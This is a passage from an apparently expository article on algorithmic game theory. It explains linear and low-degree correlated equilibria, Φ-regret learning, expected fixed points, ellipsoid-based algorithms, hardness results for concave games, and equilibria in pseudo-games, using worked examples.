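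For a disc of radius 1, the rule "move one unit to the right" has no fixed point and sends the rightmost point, (1, 0), to (2, 0). A valid rule must send (1, 0) to a point whose first coordinate is at most 1. This condition is a linear inequality in the rule's coefficients, so the ellipsoid method can use it as a cut.

The algorithm finds an ε-approximate linear correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game and log(1/ε). The same idea gives a learning algorithm whose total regret for linear rules after T rounds is of order d⁴√T, so its average regret is at most ε after d⁸/ε² rounds, up to constant factors. For full swap regret with exponentially many plans, the known bounds on the number of rounds have 1/ε in the exponent.

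### Rules that read several recommendations

The linked plans of Gil and Hana are a linear correlated equilibrium. Gil goes to the football if Hana's plan is FF or OO and to the opera otherwise, and Hana always wants to meet him. A linear rule can look up the recommendation for only one of her types at a time, which reveals nothing about where Gil is. But Hana would find him every time with the rule that makes both of her types choose football with probability

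1 − q₁ − q₂ + 2q₁q₂.

This is 1 for FF and OO, and 0 for FO and OF. The rule is a polynomial of degree 2 because it multiplies q₁ by q₂.

If Hana has ten types, the mediator can hide Gil's location from every rule of degree 9 or less. Suppose Hana has two actions per type, the mediator tosses a fair coin to choose the recommendation for each type, and Gil goes to the football exactly when an even number of these recommendations are "opera". Given any nine of the recommendations, the probability that Gil is at the football is still 1/2, but all ten together determine where he is.

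Higher degrees therefore give stronger equilibria, but they also require more coefficients. In the game with ten types and three actions, where a strategy has 20 free coordinates, the numbers needed to specify one player's rule on complete plans are:

| Recommendations that each term can read | Numbers per rule |
|---|---|
| **One (linear)** | 420 |
| **Two** | 4,020 |
| **Three** | 23,220 |
| **All ten** | 1,180,980 |

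For any fixed degree, this number is polynomial in the number of types. The degree-2 search in this game would involve two rules and therefore 8,040 unknowns.

Fixed points of a nonlinear rule φ can be PPAD-hard to find. *Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) points out that a learner who plays a distribution over strategies, rather than a single point, needs only an *expected* fixed point, which is a distribution for which the average of φ(x) equals the average of x. When payoffs are linear in each player's own choice and the players randomise independently, a rule that leaves a player's average strategy unchanged cannot change that player's expected payoff.

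For the quarter turn of Hana's square, an even lottery between FF and OO is an expected fixed point. The turn sends FF to OF and OO to FO, and the lottery's average is the centre of the square both before and after the turn.

Applying φ repeatedly, as for fixed sets, gives an approximate expected fixed point after about 1/ε steps, which is too many when ε is exponentially small. *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that takes time polynomial in d and log(1/ε).

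The algorithm uses the ellipsoid method to search for a direction v in which φ moves every point of the strategy set by more than ε. No such direction exists, because φ cannot move the point farthest in direction v any farther without leaving the set. For each v it tries, the algorithm finds this farthest point and uses its displacement as a cut. When the search ends, some weighted average of the collected displacements is nearly zero, and those weights define the distribution. If φ sends one of these farthest points outside the set, that instead proves φ is not a valid rule.

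Zhang and colleagues use this search as a subroutine of ellipsoid against hope, so one ellipsoid search runs inside another. If k numbers specify a rule, the algorithm finds an approximate Φ-equilibrium in time polynomial in k, the number of players and log(1/ε). It works for any number of players, as long as payoffs are linear in each player's own choice and expected payoffs are easy to compute.

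They also give a learning algorithm that needs poly(k)/ε² rounds. Some polynomial dependence on k is unavoidable in general, because for some sets of rules an adversary can keep the learner's average regret at ε or more for about √k rounds or a number of rounds exponential in ε^(−1/6), whichever is smaller. This limit applies to learning against an adversary. It is open whether an algorithm that reads the whole game could handle much larger sets of rules.

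### Concave payoffs

Expected fixed points are not enough when payoffs are nonlinear. In the earlier example, x is −1 or 1 with equal probability, so halving x leaves its average at 0. But if the player's payoff is −x², halving x raises the expected payoff from −1 to −1/4.

Linear rules still cause no difficulty, because the algorithm can find an actual fixed point, where applying the rule changes no one's payoff. For nonlinear rules, the subroutine would have to find a distribution where applying φ brings almost no gain under any concave payoff. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that such distributions correspond to fixed sets, which are PPAD-hard to find within the limits on support and error described earlier, but also found two ways around this obstacle.

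If the error need not be exponentially small, it is enough to apply φ repeatedly. This produces M points, each the image of the one before. The average gain from applying φ to these points is the payoff at the image of the last point minus the payoff at the first point, divided by M, because the payoffs in between cancel. With payoffs between 0 and 1, this is at most 1/M. This gives an FPTAS for Φ-equilibria in general concave games when each rule is specified by a polynomial number of coefficients.

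Exponentially small errors are possible when payoffs are quadratic in each player's own choice, as in the Cournot duopoly. If u is concave, then

u(φ(x)) − u(x) ≤ ∇u(x) · (φ(x) − x),

where ∇u(x) is the gradient of u. For a quadratic payoff the gradient is a linear function of x, so the subroutine has to consider only linear gradient functions, which take few numbers to describe. Daskalakis, Farina and Zhang had already found an algorithm for this subproblem. Combining it with the method of Zhang and colleagues gives three nested ellipsoid searches and a running time polynomial in log(1/ε). The method also works for concave polynomial payoffs of any fixed degree.

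For general concave payoffs, Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding a Φ-equilibrium to within an exponentially small error is at least as hard as finding the fixed point of a contraction. Let f be a map that multiplies the distance between any two points by at most 1 − γ. Two players choose points x and y, with payoffs −‖x − y‖ and −‖y − f(x)‖, where the double bars measure distance. The only rule either player may use is f itself. In an ε-approximate equilibrium:

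1. The players' two gains from applying f add up to ‖x − y‖ − ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ on average, because the other terms cancel. This is at least γ‖x − y‖ on average and at most 2ε, so x and y are on average at most 2ε/γ apart.
2. Player 2's own gain is at most ε. Together with the first step, this implies that the average distance between y and f(y) is at most ε(1 + 4/γ).

Some recommended y therefore approximately satisfies y = f(y). If γ is exponentially small, ε must be too, so the FPTAS does not solve this problem.

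The strength of this evidence depends on how distance is measured. For ordinary Euclidean distance, the ellipsoid method finds the fixed point of a contraction in polynomial time. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for general distances. When the distance between two points is the largest difference in any one coordinate, an algorithm by Chen, Li and Yannakakis evaluates f polynomially many times, but it takes exponential time to choose the points at which to evaluate it. The problem was traditionally thought to be hard partly because it includes simple stochastic games, the token games described earlier. The polynomial-time algorithm that Kalai reports for those games removes this reason. The problem also includes Shapley's stochastic games, in which players move simultaneously, but that algorithm does not cover them.

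The table summarises what is known about finding equilibria in time polynomial in log(1/ε). The PPAD-hardness results hold under the limits on support and error stated earlier.

| Rules | Payoffs linear in own choice | Quadratic concave payoffs | General concave payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear** | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| **Sets with polynomially many coefficients per rule, such as polynomials of fixed degree** | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | For some such sets, at least as hard as contraction fixed points; an FPTAS exists for all of them |
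| **All** | PPAD-hard for polytope games, open for Bayesian games and game trees | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard |

For nonlinear rules and curved payoffs, the algorithms require the number of players to be constant. Expected payoffs no longer depend only on each player's average point, so computing them may require summing over every combination of the players' points. If each of 30 players randomises over ten points, there are 10³⁰ combinations. Anagnostides and colleagues note that the FPTAS could avoid this restriction by estimating expected payoffs from random samples. Sampling is impractical when the error ε must be exponentially small, because the number of samples grows with 1/ε².

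### Limits that depend on other players

In a generalized game, or "pseudo-game", the strategies available to each player depend on what the others choose, as when two firms share a pipeline. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Bernasconi and others showing that the Φ-equilibria of such games need not form a convex set.

A limit on average use shows how this can happen. Suppose the average total flow through a pipeline must not exceed 1. Firm 2 sends 0 or 1 and always earns nothing. Firm 1 sends an amount x between 0 and 1, and earns x if firm 2 sends 0 and 2x if firm 2 sends 1. In one equilibrium only firm 1 uses the pipeline, and in another only firm 2 does. In both, the pipeline is full, so firm 1 cannot do better within the limit.

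Suppose a fair coin chooses between them. Firm 1 can then infer firm 2's action from its own recommendation. If firm 1 sends 1 when told to send 0, and 0 when told to send 1, the average total flow is still 1, but firm 1's expected payoff rises from 1/2 to 1. The lottery over the two equilibria is therefore not an equilibrium, whereas in games without shared limits a lottery over equilibria always is.

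### When the weaker equilibrium is enough

Whether players would obey a linear correlated equilibrium depends on what the mediator reveals. In a Bayesian game, the mediator can keep the plans secret and tell each player only the action for the type they report. Players then have only linear deviations, so they can't gain by disobeying. If they can see complete plans, they may have a profitable deviation. Under the linked plans, Hana would raise her expected payoff from 1/2 to 1 by disobeying.

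In other convex games, the mediator may have nothing to hide. Suppose player 1 picks x between 0 and 1 and receives xy, while player 2 picks y between −1 and 1 and always receives 0. With probability 1/2, the mediator recommends x = 1/2 and y = 1. Otherwise it recommends y = −1 and either x = 0 or x = 1, with equal probability. Both y and xy average 0, so every linear rule for changing the recommendation leaves player 1 with an expected payoff of 0. But player 1 knows that y is 1 when told to play 1/2, and could earn 1/2 on average by playing 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. The quadratic rule 4x(1 − x) does this, so the distribution would not be an equilibrium if players could also use degree-2 rules.

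To avoid exploitation by a strategic opponent, a learner needs at least low regret for linear rules. Daskalakis and colleagues cite a result by Mansour and others that establishes this for two-player Bayesian games. Profile swap regret, which determines exactly when a learner is safe, is at least as demanding. This is because a linear rule's gain depends only on the average matrix Z and cannot exceed what the learner would gain from best replies, however Z is split into pairs of strategies.
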